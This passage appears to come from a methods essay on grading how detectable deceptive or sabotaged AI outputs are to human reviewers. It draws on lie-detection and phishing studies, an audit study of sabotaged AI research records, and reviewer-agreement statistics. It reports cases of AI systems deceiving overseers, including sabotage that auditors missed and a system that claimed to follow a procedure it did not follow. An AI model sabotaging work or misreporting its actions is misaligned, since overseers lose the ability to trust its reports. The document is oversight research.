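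Most tests of reviewers use half bad items, so they probably make deception look easier to detect than it is at work. Testing at realistic rates is expensive. At 1%, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each output would need 50 hours to get through 300 of them and would meet only three bad ones. Sawyer and Hancock found that accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, which offers a cheaper approach. If that pattern holds for AI outputs, each fourfold cut in the rate costs about the same amount of accuracy. A team whose reviewers caught 80% of bad outputs at a 20% rate and 70% at a 5% rate could then expect about 60% at a rate just above 1%. (These catch rates are invented, and the extrapolation would need checking on at least a few reviewers.)

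Lie detection researchers disagree about why rarity should matter. In 2014, the communication researcher Timothy Levine proposed truth-default theory, according to which people normally presume that others are honest and consider deception only when something triggers suspicion. The presumption usually serves them well because most communication is honest, but it leaves them open to the occasional lie. Levine traces the idea to an early experiment in which participants still leaned towards believing what they heard even after the researchers had made them highly suspicious. On this theory, an output with high contextual fit would contain nothing to trigger suspicion.

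Street objects that the theory describes people's judgements better than it predicts them. Its list of triggers is open-ended, so anything that leads someone to suspect a lie can count as a trigger after the fact. Street proposes instead that people make an informed guess, relying on evidence about the particular statement when it is strong and on what they know about the situation when it is weak. They should therefore lean towards disbelief where they expect most people to lie. In a later experiment that supports this account, participants learned how reliable four cues were and were then told either that most speakers would lie or that most would tell the truth. This information swayed their judgements when the cues were useless, and had less effect or none as the cues became more reliable.

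Both accounts predict that reviewers who rarely see deception will tend to accept what they read, but they differ about warnings. If Levine is right, a general warning may leave much of the presumption of honesty in place. If Street is right, telling reviewers that half the outputs are bad should make them suspicious of any output without clear evidence either way, including sound ones. Street's account also supports adding the cue-by-fit interaction suggested earlier to the statistical model, since fit should matter less when a cue is conclusive. For example, once a manager has read about the leaking seal in the full report, the plausibility of the summary hardly matters.

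Researchers also disagree about whether suspicion does harm. Stel and colleagues claim that distrustful people become worse at recognising the truth because they rely more deliberately on false beliefs about cues. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, disputes this claim and considers the mechanism implausible. Hartwig and Bond's finding that wrong cues are a minor cause of poor lie detection gives Levine some support. The disagreement is another reason to keep warnings out of the fit score.

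### Reviewers with AI assistance

An accurate AI assistant doesn't make its user equally accurate. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge ten written statements each, about experiences such as a car accident or a missed work deadline. Each statement came with a verdict from a supposed AI lie detector, which the researchers had set to be right either 89% or 54% of the time. Participants knew its accuracy and saw how confident it was in each verdict.

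| | Lie detector alone (AUROC) | People using it (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| 89% accurate | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 54% accurate | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The better detector probably helped the people who had it, although they would have done best to copy it. The study had no group without a detector, but people with the nearly useless one scored 0.57, which is a rough guide to how people would do alone.

Participants resisted the detector's accusations of lying more than its verdicts of honesty. On a 100-point scale, they moved accusations an average of 19 points towards honesty, but moved verdicts of honesty only five points towards lying. They departed further from accusations made with higher confidence. This is partly because a rating near the end of the scale has more room to move towards the middle, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the size of their disagreement with verdicts of honesty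 did not vary significantly with confidence. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overestimate their own ability to spot lies, presume honesty, and worry about the social consequences of a false accusation. Those consequences may matter less when the accused is software, unless a colleague has already relied on its work.

In the fact-checking study, people trusted the AI assistant too much when it was wrong. The assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, but only 60.5% of the 280 on which it was least confident. People working alone were right about 69.3% of those 280. Jain and colleagues focused on these sentences and varied how much of the assistant's work people could see.

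Raters who saw only the search results and quoted evidence improved to 73.3% accuracy. Showing raters the assistant's reasoning and verdict as well produced no significant overall gain. It raised their accuracy to about 85% on sentences the assistant had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters on sentences it had misjudged. With the evidence alone, raters reached 79.3% when the assistant was right and did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Another group saw two opposing arguments from the AI, which neither helped nor hurt their accuracy, perhaps because there was so much text that people ignored it.

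Accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of people shown the quoted evidence decided the rest. The same division with unaided people reached 89.3%. Practice may account for some of the difference, because people from earlier rounds could take part again in the round with evidence. By the last round, the evidence no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

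In both studies, people partly followed the AI and partly followed their own judgement. This lowers accuracy when the AI is much better than they are, and also when it is worse, so the results can be consistent even though people trusted the lie detector too little and the fact-checker too much. Fact-checking also differs from detecting deception, because an inaccurate sentence may be an honest error. Still, quoted evidence helps a reviewer looking for either inaccuracy or deception, because the reviewer can check it.

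For the pump summary, the choice of tool could matter more than any feature of the text. A tool that extracts every test result from the 120-page report would show the manager the leak within a minute. A tool that only rates the summary as accurate, with 90% confidence, would give the manager another reason to stop reading. "Managers with AI assistance" would describe the reviewers in both cases, so a difficulty grade has to specify the tool, what it displayed, and its accuracy on outputs of the same kind. An overall accuracy figure such as 87.7% would be misleading if the tool is right only 60% of the time on that kind of output.

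## Whether a difficulty grade predicts what reviewers miss

A team can describe its reviewers, tools and time limits exactly and still produce grades that don't match what the reviewers miss. Psychologists who design tests distinguish several ways this can happen. A grade lacks construct validity if it measures something other than detectability, such as the length of an output or the technical difficulty of its subject. It lacks predictive validity if it fits the outputs the team used to develop it but not new ones. It lacks external validity if it predicts what reviewers miss in a test but not in their ordinary work.

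Checking any of these means comparing grades with misses, so the team first has to decide what a miss is.

### What counts as a miss

People can click on an email, or delete it, for different reasons. Hu and Wang (2018), in *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, asked 425 people to play an office employee and say how they would respond to several emails. Among those who saw no security warnings, 20% said they would delete a phishing email about a delayed message, while 45% said they would delete a genuine welcome message from Twitter. People evidently delete emails because they don't want them, so a trainer who counted deletions as detections would mostly be measuring lack of interest.

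Someone reviewing an AI output can become suspicious of it, name what is wrong with it, or block it. Shenoy and colleagues measured suspicion and naming in their study of sabotaged AI research. Auditors completed 104 audits of 22 research records, and 55 of the audits covered sabotaged records. The table applies four definitions of success to those 55 audits. A major flaw is one that seriously distorts the experiment's main conclusion.

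| What counts as catching the sabotage | Successful audits (of 55) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rating sabotage more likely than not | 30 | 45% |
| Identifying a major flaw at least in part | 23 | 58% |
| Fully identifying a major flaw | 17 | 69% |
| Fully identifying every major flaw | 8 | 85% |

Counting each flaw separately gives another figure. Auditors had 155 chances to identify a flaw, and fully identified it in 17% of them.

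Luck contributed most to the figure for suspicion. Auditors also rated sabotage more likely than not in 17 of the 49 audits of honest records, so some of the 30 successes probably came from auditors who suspected sabotage for the wrong reasons. This is why their AUROC was only 0.59.

A reviewer can name a flaw without being suspicious, so naming one isn't simply a stricter form of suspicion. All three auditors of one sabotaged record put the chance of sabotage below 50%, including the one who had correctly identified the flaw. This was possible because auditors had to submit five guesses about what might be wrong, and a correct guess earned credit however unsure the auditor was. Their median confidence was 30% in the correct guesses and 20% in the others.

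A difficulty grade can therefore predict one outcome correctly and another incorrectly. In the cases that the saboteur had rated hardest to detect ("very difficult"), no auditor even partly identified a flaw. Yet auditors distinguished those cases from honest ones better than usual, with an AUROC of 0.75. The higher AUROC may be chance, because there were only two distinct cases with this rating. Still, the rating predicted whether auditors would identify a flaw far better than it predicted whether they would be suspicious.

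The study did not measure whether reviewers blocked the work, which depends on more than what they believe about it. A manager may doubt the pump summary and still approve the purchase because the supplier's offer ends that day. It makes sense to record a suspicion rating, the reviewer's account of the fault and the final decision separately, then grade difficulty for whichever of these the team relies on. Suspicion is enough if a flag only triggers a second review, but someone has to identify the fault if the team plans to repair the work.

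The cut-off for counting a deception as caught needs to be fixed too. In their email test, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues counted a phishing email as caught if the participant called it either "possibly" or "definitely" suspicious. Counting only "definitely" could have made the emails look harder to detect, even if participants' judgments stayed the same.

### Detectability or something else

Long outputs are usually harder to review, so a grader may give them high grades without judging the deception at all. A team can check for this with three correlations. Suppose that grades have a correlation of 0.35 with miss rates, which looks useful. But length has a correlation of 0.5 with miss rates and 0.7 with the grades. The quantity to look at is:

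(grade with misses) − (length with misses) × (grade with length)

The grade's correlation with miss rates (0.35) equals length's correlation with miss rates (0.5) multiplied by the grade's correlation with length (0.7), so the grade adds nothing to what length already predicts. Even a grade that predicted miss rates as well as length does, with a correlation of 0.5, would add little if its correlation with length were still 0.7. Length alone would explain 25% of the variation in miss rates, and the two together about 29%.

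Graders are also likely to confuse how serious a deception is with how hard it is to detect. Shenoy and colleagues had AI models score how far each sabotaged report's conclusions departed from those of an honest version. Over the twelve sabotaged records, these scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with the auditors' suspicion and 0.32 with their success at identifying major flaws, though we might expect bigger deceptions to be easier to notice. Harm therefore needs its own scale, and the chance that a leaking pump could injure somebody is not a reason to grade the pump summary "very difficult".

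Detectability is harder to separate from the technical difficulty of the subject. One way is to pair each bad output with a sound version of the same work. For the pump summary, the sound version would be a second page of the same length and style that mentions the leak. If managers flag both versions equally often, they are reacting to the subject or the style, and a grade that predicts their flags doesn't measure how detectable the omission is.

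In the audit study, Shenoy and colleagues subtracted auditors' average suspicion of the honest version of each experiment, and the correlation between suspicion and the size of the distortion rose from 0.10 to 0.51. Both figures are rough because there were only twelve records, but some experiments may look more suspicious than others whether or not anyone has sabotaged them.

Paired versions also have a drawback, because editing a deceptive output into a sound one may leave traces of the original. Hakim and colleagues made safe emails for their suspicion test by correcting the grammar and softening the aggressive tone of simulated phishing emails, while keeping the topic, length and request almost the same. Participants found these emails less suspicious than the phishing ones but more suspicious than real safe emails from the researchers' own inboxes. A test therefore also needs ordinary,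 unedited sound outputs.

### Predicting misses on new items

The audit study may also contain the closest thing so far to a test of an advance difficulty grade for AI work. The saboteur rated in advance how easy each sabotage would be to detect, and these ratings exist for 11 of the 12 sabotaged records. They had a correlation of 0.53 with how well the auditors identified the flaws, and a rank correlation of 0.65.

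Those figures are encouraging, but 11 records are too few to establish much. By the usual formula, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.53 runs from about −0.10 to 0.86, so the data are consistent with anything from a useless grade to an excellent one. Leaving out one experiment at a time gave correlations between 0.36 and 0.64. Two of the records are nearly identical, so there are only ten separate cases. With 60 records, the same correlation would have an interval of about 0.3 to 0.7, which would rule out a useless grade.

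Noise in the audits, by contrast, lowers the measured correlation. Each record had so few auditors that its average score depended partly on who happened to get it, so even a perfect grade would have had a correlation below 1 with these scores.

Shenoy and colleagues gave nine AI models the same task. Each model saw every record with a description of its flaws and forecast how well human auditors would do. The forecasts' correlations with the results ranged from −0.05 to 0.71, and three models did better than the saboteur. This doesn't justify choosing the top model as grader, because chance could explain the spread. If all nine models had a true correlation of 0.4 and made independent errors, their results on only 11 records would typically range from about −0.1 to 0.7. The top model's 0.71 is probably an overestimate, and only a test on new records could show whether it is really better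 than the others.

The number of times the researcher edited files during an experiment predicted auditors' success about as well as the saboteur did. It had a correlation of 0.53 with how well auditors identified the major flaws, and records with more edits were easier. (The outcome here differs slightly from the one used for the saboteur, since it leaves out minor flaws and covers all twelve records.) There was no strong reason to expect this correlation, and two other measures of size, the experiment's budget and the amount of stored data, predicted almost nothing, so the match may well be a coincidence. Still, the saboteur knew every flaw and predicted only about as well as a count of file edits, so the saboteur's 0.53 is weak evidence of skill.

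Exam designers have tried to predict difficulty with much more data. *Findings from the First Shared Task on Automated Prediction of Difficulty* (Yaneva, North and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest to predict how hard multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam would be. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) gives the results for 201 questions that the teams had not trained on. The winner's squared error was only about 8% lower than that of a method that always guessed the average difficulty. More than half of the 43 entries did worse than that method, which ranked 16th.

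A shortage of questions was probably not the only reason. An earlier project with 12,038 questions reached a correlation of only 0.32, and no single text feature did better than about 0.11. Its researchers pointed out that the exam's writers follow rules against padding, misleading details and wording that gives away the answer. These rules remove most of the surface differences that might have predicted difficulty. Fluent AI outputs may also differ little on the surface, so cues that a grader can see just by reading may be less useful for them too.

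Xiong and colleagues did better by asking language models which of two questions was harder. They turned the answers into a single scale with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A judged harder than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(difficulty of A − difficulty of B)))

This has the same form as the Rasch model, with a second question in place of the person. The comparisons predicted real difficulty better than direct ratings from the same models did. Combined with other signals, they reached a rank correlation of 0.447 on the contest's test questions and 0.494 on an exam for physician assistants. Comparisons might also suit people who grade AI outputs, because it is easier to judge whether a manager would be more likely to miss the leak or the inflated forecast than to score the leak on a scale from 0 to 8.

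However, the stronger model Claude Opus 5 did about as well with a single direct rating of each question (0.443 and 0.488). A rank correlation below 0.5 also leaves a lot unexplained. Exam difficulty should be easier to predict than what reviewers miss, because every exam question has an agreed answer and many candidates have attempted it under the same conditions.

### Planted deceptions and natural ones

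All the sabotage in the audit study was planted, and nobody knows how closely it resembles what an AI system might do unprompted. Testing a grade on cases that arose naturally would avoid this problem, but such cases may be rare, and the most important ones go undetected, so they can't be used in the test.

In the earlier base-rate calculation by Shenoy and colleagues, 1% of 10,000 records are sabotaged. Auditors who performed as they did in the study would flag about 55 of the 100 sabotaged records and 3,435 of the honest ones, and the audits would take 15,000 hours at 90 minutes each. The other 45 sabotaged records would pass undetected, and those are the misses that a difficulty grade is supposed to predict. Passing an audit would lower the chance that a record was sabotaged only from 1% to about 0.7%.

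The calculation assumes auditors would behave the same way if they knew sabotage was rare. Sawyer and Hancock's experiment with rare email attacks suggests they might miss even more of it.

A reviewer who finds a suspicious case still has to work out what kind of behavior it shows. Smith and colleagues distinguish strategic deception from simpler kinds, using examples from animals and people. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs based on what they expect the opponent to think. A language model trained by researchers to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to the opossum, even though its answers are false and somebody might believe them.

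Role-play creates a similar doubt. One scenario in a published honesty test casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, wrote its reply like a scene from a thriller, describing its own rigid posture and rush of adrenaline. It told the president that everything was secure, which the test would score as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to fool anyone. When they asked the model who would write prompts like those in the test, its most common guesses included AI safety researchers.

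Instructions can also change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think its belief about itself may really have changed, in which case the false answer was not a lie. Examples from everyday use don't remove these doubts, because there are usually even more possible explanations for what the system did.

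These doubts are a serious problem for building a detector of deceptive intent, but less so for grading difficulty, because the reviewer faces the same false summary whether or not the system intended to deceive. Grading does require that planted outputs look like natural ones to the reviewer, and they may not. A theatrical answer is easier to catch than a dull one, and a system that learned from feedback to persuade its evaluators could be harder to catch than anything a test designer would write.

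Planted cases allow comparisons between items because the team knows exactly what is wrong with each. The pump summary and the sales forecast from the earlier example have predicted difficulties of 1.6 and −0.6, so an average reviewer would catch them 17% and 65% of the time. If natural versions of both were harder by 0.8, those rates would fall to 8% and 45%. The test would then have overestimated both catch rates but still ranked the two items correctly. The order would reverse only if the increase in difficulty were more than 2.2 larger for the forecast than for the summary. Large differences between planted items are therefore fairly reliable, but small differences and exact miss rates are not.

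Phishing researchers can compare simulated attacks with real ones directly, because real phishing emails are easy to find. In the test by Hakim and colleagues, half of the phishing emails each student saw were genuine attacks from public collections, and the rest were simulations. The students found both kinds equally suspicious on average, and those who were more suspicious of one tended to be more suspicious of the other (a correlation of 0.45). This supports using planted items, but the researchers had picked genuine emails that ranged from obvious to convincing, which makes the equal averages weaker evidence. Public collections also contain only attacks that somebody recognised, so the most successful ones may be missing.

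Ordinary mistakes by AI systems are another source of natural faults, but they don't appear reliably. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) examines tests in which candidates may use AI and must correct its mistakes. The rate at which a model left a given kind of fault in its work ranged from 0 to 10 in 10 across tasks and versions. In one task, adding six facts that made no difference to the human's job cut the rate from 9 in 10 to 4 in 10. When the experimenters pasted in the materials piece by piece, the fault appeared every time. A team using natural faults should therefore save the faulty output and show every reviewer the same copy instead of regenerating it.

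### From the test to the job

Hu and Wang repeated part of their role-play in real inboxes. They recruited another 488 people for what looked like a survey of email habits and let them think it had ended. Ten days later, they sent a phishing email in the recruitment platform's name. They used the delayed-delivery message that had drawn the most clicks in the role-play and added a security warning for half of the recipients.

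| | Role-play | Real inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked, no warning | 44% | 48.9% (46 of 94 who opened it) |
| Effect of the warning | Significantly fewer clicks on all four phishing emails | 37.2% clicked (32 of 86), not a significant drop (p = 0.13) |

The role-play estimated fairly accurately how tempting the email was without a warning. It seems to have exaggerated how much the warning helped, perhaps because people read the whole screen when they know they have to respond to each email. But the field result is too imprecise to confirm this. It covers one email and is compatible with anything from a slight increase in clicks to a drop of about 26 percentage points.

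If the pattern holds for AI outputs, an item's overall difficulty in a test will apply to real review work better than the weight of each cue. Reviewers in a test look for cues because they expect to find something. At work they may never notice the same cues, so weights from a test would make outputs with many cues seem easier to catch than they are.

People's test scores also tend to be poor predictors of what happens outside the test. In *Replication*, Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017) gave a phishing detection task to people whose home computers were already part of a long-term study of security habits. Those who did better also reported more careful security intentions in a questionnaire, which suggests that the task measures something real. But participants' scores were unrelated to whether their computers contained malicious software or files, or had visited malicious web addresses.

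That result doesn't show that the task is worthless, because the outcome was only distantly related to the skill being tested. Malicious software can reach a computer in many ways that don't involve email. The more direct comparisons by Hakim and colleagues and Pehlivanoglu and colleagues did find weak links between performance on the test and in the field.

A team that reviews AI outputs can more closely measure what its reviewers miss in practice by planting known bad outputs in their ordinary work and recording whether they catch them. Reviewers would agree beforehand to occasional tests without knowing when they would come, and somebody would have to withdraw each planted output before anyone relied on it. If 20 reviewers each check 30 outputs a week and one output in a hundred is planted, they would make six test judgements a week, or about 300 in a working year. That is enough for five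 judgements on each of 60 planted outputs, at a rate low enough to resemble real conditions.

### Three tests for a grade

The team should write down the grades, the definition of a miss and its planned comparison before any reviewer sees the outputs. The saboteur's ratings met this standard, but NIST's original exercises did not, because they were also used to help set the scale's cut-offs.

The team should then score the grade on outputs that played no part in developing it. Otherwise, even worthless features will appear to work. If an analyst fits weights to *k* features that have nothing to do with difficulty, using *n* outputs, the share of variation they seem to explain will average:

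k / (n − 1)

With four features and 11 outputs, this share is 40%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, so pure noise would look slightly better than the saboteur did. With 60 outputs, the share falls to 7%. The apparent success would disappear on new outputs. When outputs are divided into old and new, two versions of the same task have to stay in the same group, or the analyst will be testing the grade on near-copies of the outputs used to fit it.

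The grade should also predict reviewers' misses better than a simple baseline does, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a test whose designers wanted questions that candidates couldn't pass by simply copying an AI's answer. Ten of the 16 questions met this requirement when judged by the work they asked for. When the designers tried the strongest low-effort strategies they could think of, only three of the ten still met it in every condition. Likewise, a difficulty grade that predicts misses better than guessing the average may do worse than the output's length, the number of file edits or one quick rating from a good AI model.

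Teams that want to interpret a catch rate need predicted miss rates that are about right, as well as outputs ranked in the right order. The Brier score measures how accurate the predictions are by taking the average squared gap between each predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. The auditors' estimates ranked sabotaged records above honest ones slightly more often than chance, but their Brier score was 0.264, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Similarly, a grader who predicts that managers will miss one output 90% of the time and another 60% may have the order right and still be far off on both rates.

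One person's guess is probably the hardest baseline for a new scale to beat. In the fintech field test, labels that didn't follow NIST's formula still separated tempting emails from less tempting ones. Before adopting a worksheet of cues and fit scores, a team should ask an experienced reviewer how often colleagues would miss each output, then compare both sets of predictions with the actual miss rates. If the worksheet does no better, the team can use the reviewer's guesses, which take less work.

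## How much graders and reviewers differ

An experienced reviewer's guesses may be good, but another's might differ. Graders can disagree about an output's grade, and reviewers can differ in which outputs they catch. A team should measure these differences separately. If two graders give the pump summary different grades for the same kind of reviewer, at least one grade is wrong. But the grading may be sound even if an engineer notices the missing leak and a manager doesn't.

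### Agreement between graders

Dawkins and Jacobs (2023), in *How to Scale a Phish*, asked people who run phishing exercises at five organisations to grade one of their own emails with the Phish Scale before they saw its click rate. Two of the five participants (40%) found it difficult or very difficult to rate the elements of premise alignment. Two participants thought the first two elements, imitating a workplace process and being relevant to the job, were too similar. Four of the five still found the scale useful.

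Each participant graded a different email, so the study can't show whether two people would grade the same email alike. Two emails rated "very difficult" had click rates of only 3.40% and 7.43%, which Steves and colleagues would have expected from the least difficult emails. The graders may have overrated the difficulty, or the staff may have been unusually careful. One of the two trainers thought the click rate matched the grade, and the other didn't.

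Barrientos, Jacobs and Dawkins (2021) reported that NIST was working on the scale's repeatability and trying to make it less subjective. NIST's *Phishing* page, updated in July 2026, lists no study since 2023 of how people apply the scale. Figures for how often two graders agree are hard to find.

Anyone who measures this needs to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two graders sort 50 outputs into "hard" and "easy". Both call five outputs hard and 35 easy, and each calls another five hard that the other calls easy. They agree on 80% of the outputs, which sounds good. But each of them calls only 20% of outputs hard, so they would agree 68% of the time if they assigned those grades at random (4% on "hard" and 64% on "easy"). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

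kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. If both graders had called half the outputs hard, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

Correcting for chance agreement matters in real data too. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), three people rated the relevance of search results from a collection of engineering documents as 0, 1 or 2. One pair agreed on 76.7% of the items and another on 77.2%, but their kappas were 0.51 and 0.36. From these figures, chance agreement works out to about 52% for the first pair and 64% for the second. The third pair's kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.52 when the researchers used a weighted version, which treats a one-step disagreement as less serious than a two-step one. The weighted version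 would suit difficulty grades, which are also ordered.

People can agree very well about features that are easy to see. In *Phishing Codebook* (2024), two people coded 50 phishing emails with an average kappa of 0.93, including 0.96 for threatening language and 0.80 for urgency. The researchers chose features because they were conspicuous, so this is probably close to the highest agreement a team can reach. Graders of AI outputs are likely to agree more about visible cues than about contextual fit, because judging fit requires them to imagine what somebody else expects.

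### Reviewers who see only the text

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two people. Suppose three reviewers judge four outputs. All three flag the first, two flag the second, one flags the third and nobody flags the fourth. Every pair of reviewers agrees on the first and fourth outputs, but only one pair in three agrees on each of the others, so average agreement is 67%. Half of the judgements are flags, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.33.

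In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) studied whether AI systems follow the procedures they are given. In one task, a user told a system to open 50 files one at a time. The system typically agreed and then processed them all with a single command. Ten people without special expertise tried to classify 29 matched pairs of sessions from the text alone, without logs of what the system did. Shin excluded one person who had seen information about the system's tool use. The other nine had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.13, and the majority did not correctly identify any of the 15 sessions in which the system had complied.

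A score of zero out of 15 may be no worse than guessing. Shin's baseline for guessing implies three possible answers. If nine people chose among them at random, at least five would pick the right answer in about two of the 15 sessions on average, and there is about a one in ten chance that this would happen in none of them. Shin also gave the text to six AI models, which were right 40–53% of the time on average. Their scores aren't clear evidence of skill, since calling every session compliant would have been right for 15 of the 29 sessions, or 52%.

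The task was deliberately hard because the decisive evidence was in the logs, which the reviewers did not have. Managers who read the pump summary without the full report are in a similar position. The low kappa is plausible for reviewers with so little evidence, but it is a poor guide to how well reviewers with the logs would agree. Shin argues that no reader, human or AI, can reliably recover the system's behaviour from text. The mathematics supports this only for behaviour that leaves no trace in the text, and some systems may leave traces.

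The sample is also very small. Including the tenth person, who had the best information in the group, lowers kappa from 0.13 to 0.074. Adding a better-informed reviewer therefore reduced agreement, and high agreement can mean that everyone has been fooled in the same way.

A low kappa doesn't show that some reviewers are more skilled than others, because nine equally unskilled people who guess independently will have a kappa near zero. To find out whether reviewers differ in skill, researchers have to check whether the same people keep doing well.

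### Skill and readiness to believe

The psychologists Bond and DePaulo examined this in 2008 using 247 samples of people judging whether others were lying. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) summarises their results. The table shows how consistent each trait was, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

| Trait | Consistency (alpha) |
|---|---|
| Judges' accuracy | 0.13 |
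| Judges' readiness to believe | 0.43 |
| How easily judges could tell whether a speaker was lying | 0.67 |
| How honest a speaker seemed, lying or not | 0.75 |

A judge who did well with some speakers was hardly more likely to do well with others. Judges differed more consistently in how readily they believed people, and speakers differed most of all. Judges' accuracy on lies was also almost uncorrelated with their accuracy on truths (a correlation of −0.09), though skilled judges should do well on both.

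The contrast is somewhat smaller than the alphas suggest. The samples included 12,704 judges and 6,060 speakers, so the average speaker's score was based on about twice as many judgements as the average judge's, which makes speakers' scores steadier. But even after Bond and DePaulo corrected for measurement error, skill varied considerably less than the other three traits.

Law and colleagues had 126 English-speaking students judge 12 people speaking German. They reasoned that when students couldn't rely on the words, some would prove better than others at reading voices and faces. In a second study, 117 German speakers judged a longer set. Neither study found reliable differences in skill, although the 12 speakers in the first were too few to measure one person's skill well. A few exceptional judges may still exist. In *Deception Detection Expertise* (2008), Gary Bond (not the Bond of Bond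 and DePaulo) identified two correctional officers who were over 80% accurate in the first of two assessments. People that rare would barely affect the spread of ability in an ordinary team.

Skill seems to vary more when people judge emails. In the email-sorting test by Kleitman and colleagues, students' total scores would have a reliability of roughly 0.7, far above 0.13, if their scores on phishing and genuine emails were about equally spread out. The test's generous scoring of requests for more information may explain some of the difference.

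Kleitman and colleagues also found that personal factors, including intelligence and knowledge of phishing, accounted for about 54% of the variation in how well students handled phishing emails. The figure is less impressive than it sounds because one factor was how malicious the students thought the emails were, which is close to the judgement the researchers were trying to explain.

Experience with technical cues may matter too. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* found that people who made better use of cues were better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones while doing another task. It cites similar links between cue use and performance among pilots, air traffic controllers and software engineers. None of these groups was looking for sabotage in AI work, so this evidence is indirect. But expertise probably matters for detecting sabotage, because a technical report may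 contain a conclusive cue that only an expert would know where to find.

If items vary more than people do, grading items is worthwhile, since most of what makes one catch rate lower than another will be in the items. It also makes difficulty easier to measure, because an output's miss rate won't depend much on which reviewers judged it. But item response theory (IRT) has less to offer. For a test of items that reviewers catch about half the time, the reliability of the ability estimates is roughly:

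reliability = ability variance / (ability variance + 4 / number of items)

If the standard deviation of ability is 1 logit, a test with 20 bad outputs has a reliability of 0.83. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the reliability falls to 0.17, and the team would need more than 230 bad outputs to raise it to 0.7. Estimates of discrimination also get worse, because they depend on comparing strong reviewers with weak ones. A team of similar reviewers might as well use plain miss rates and false-alarm rates, and save IRT for groups that mix engineers with managers.

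### Separating difficulty, skill and leniency

The many-facet Rasch model, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends for human scoring, adds a term for the person who assigns the rating. For graders of AI outputs, it could look like this:

log(P(grade *k*) / P(grade *k* − 1)) = difficulty of output − strictness of grader − threshold for grade *k*

If graders score several elements, each element gets its own term. Suppose an output has a difficulty of 1.2, and the threshold between "moderately difficult" and "very difficult" is 0.5. For a grader with a strictness of 0, the right-hand side is 0.7, so when choosing between these two grades, the grader picks "very difficult" 67% of the time. For a grader with a strictness of 1, the right-hand side is −0.3, and the grader picks "very difficult" 43% of the time. If these two graded different batches, the first grader's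 batch would look harder even if both batches were equally difficult. The model can correct for this if the graders grade some of the same outputs.

Reviewers need two terms each, because skill and leniency both affect how many bad outputs they flag. One simple version, which nobody appears to have tested on AI outputs, is:

log-odds of flagging a sound output = readiness to flag

log-odds of flagging a bad output = readiness to flag + skill − difficulty

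Suppose one reviewer has a readiness of −2 and a skill of 2, and another has 0 for both. Each will catch a bad output of difficulty 0 half the time, but the first wrongly flags only 12% of sound outputs, while the second flags 50%. No analysis could tell the two reviewers apart if the test included only bad outputs.

In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) had 30 people each judge the same 146 invented workplace emails. The participants caught 74.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the legitimate ones. The analysis included a separate term for each person and each email, to separate differences between people from differences between emails. Each additional cue, such as urgent language or an outside sender, raised the odds of flagging an email by about 46%, whether it was phishing or legitimate.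 The cues made people more suspicious in general, so a grader who counted them would be partly predicting false alarms.

Generalizability theory answers a more practical question, which is how many graders a team needs. An analyst first estimates how much of the variation in grades comes from differences between outputs, how much from some graders being stricter than others, and how much from everything else, such as two graders disagreeing about one output in particular. The analyst can then predict how dependable the average grade would be with more graders:

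dependability = output variance / (output variance + (grader variance + remaining variance) / number of graders)

Suppose the variances are 4 for outputs, 1 for graders and 3 for everything else (these numbers are invented). Dependability is then 0.50 with one grader and 0.75 with three. If the same three people grade every output and the team needs only the ranking, differences in their strictness don't matter, so the analyst can drop the grader variance, which raises dependability to 0.80.

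*Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) points out that dependability depends on the design and the population as well as the instrument. If the outputs were more alike, with a variance of 1 instead of 4, the same three graders would have a dependability of only 0.43. A worksheet that works well on a mixed set of outputs may therefore be nearly useless for telling very difficult ones apart. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) reports a related check for the many-facet model, item separation reliability, which indicates whether the estimated differences between items are large compared with the error in measuring them.

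### How many reviewers each output needs

Even if all reviewers were equally skilled, a miss rate based on a few of them would be imprecise. The standard error of a detection rate *p* measured with *n* reviewers is:

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

If 20% of reviewers would catch a flaw, an estimate of that rate from five reviewers has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 5), or 18 percentage points, compared with about 6 points from fifty reviewers. With five reviewers, there is a 33% chance that nobody catches the flaw and a 26% chance that at least two do, so the same flaw could look undetectable in one study and fairly easy to detect in another. Many of the flaws that every auditor missed in the sabotage study could have a similar detection rate, since each was audited only three to six times.

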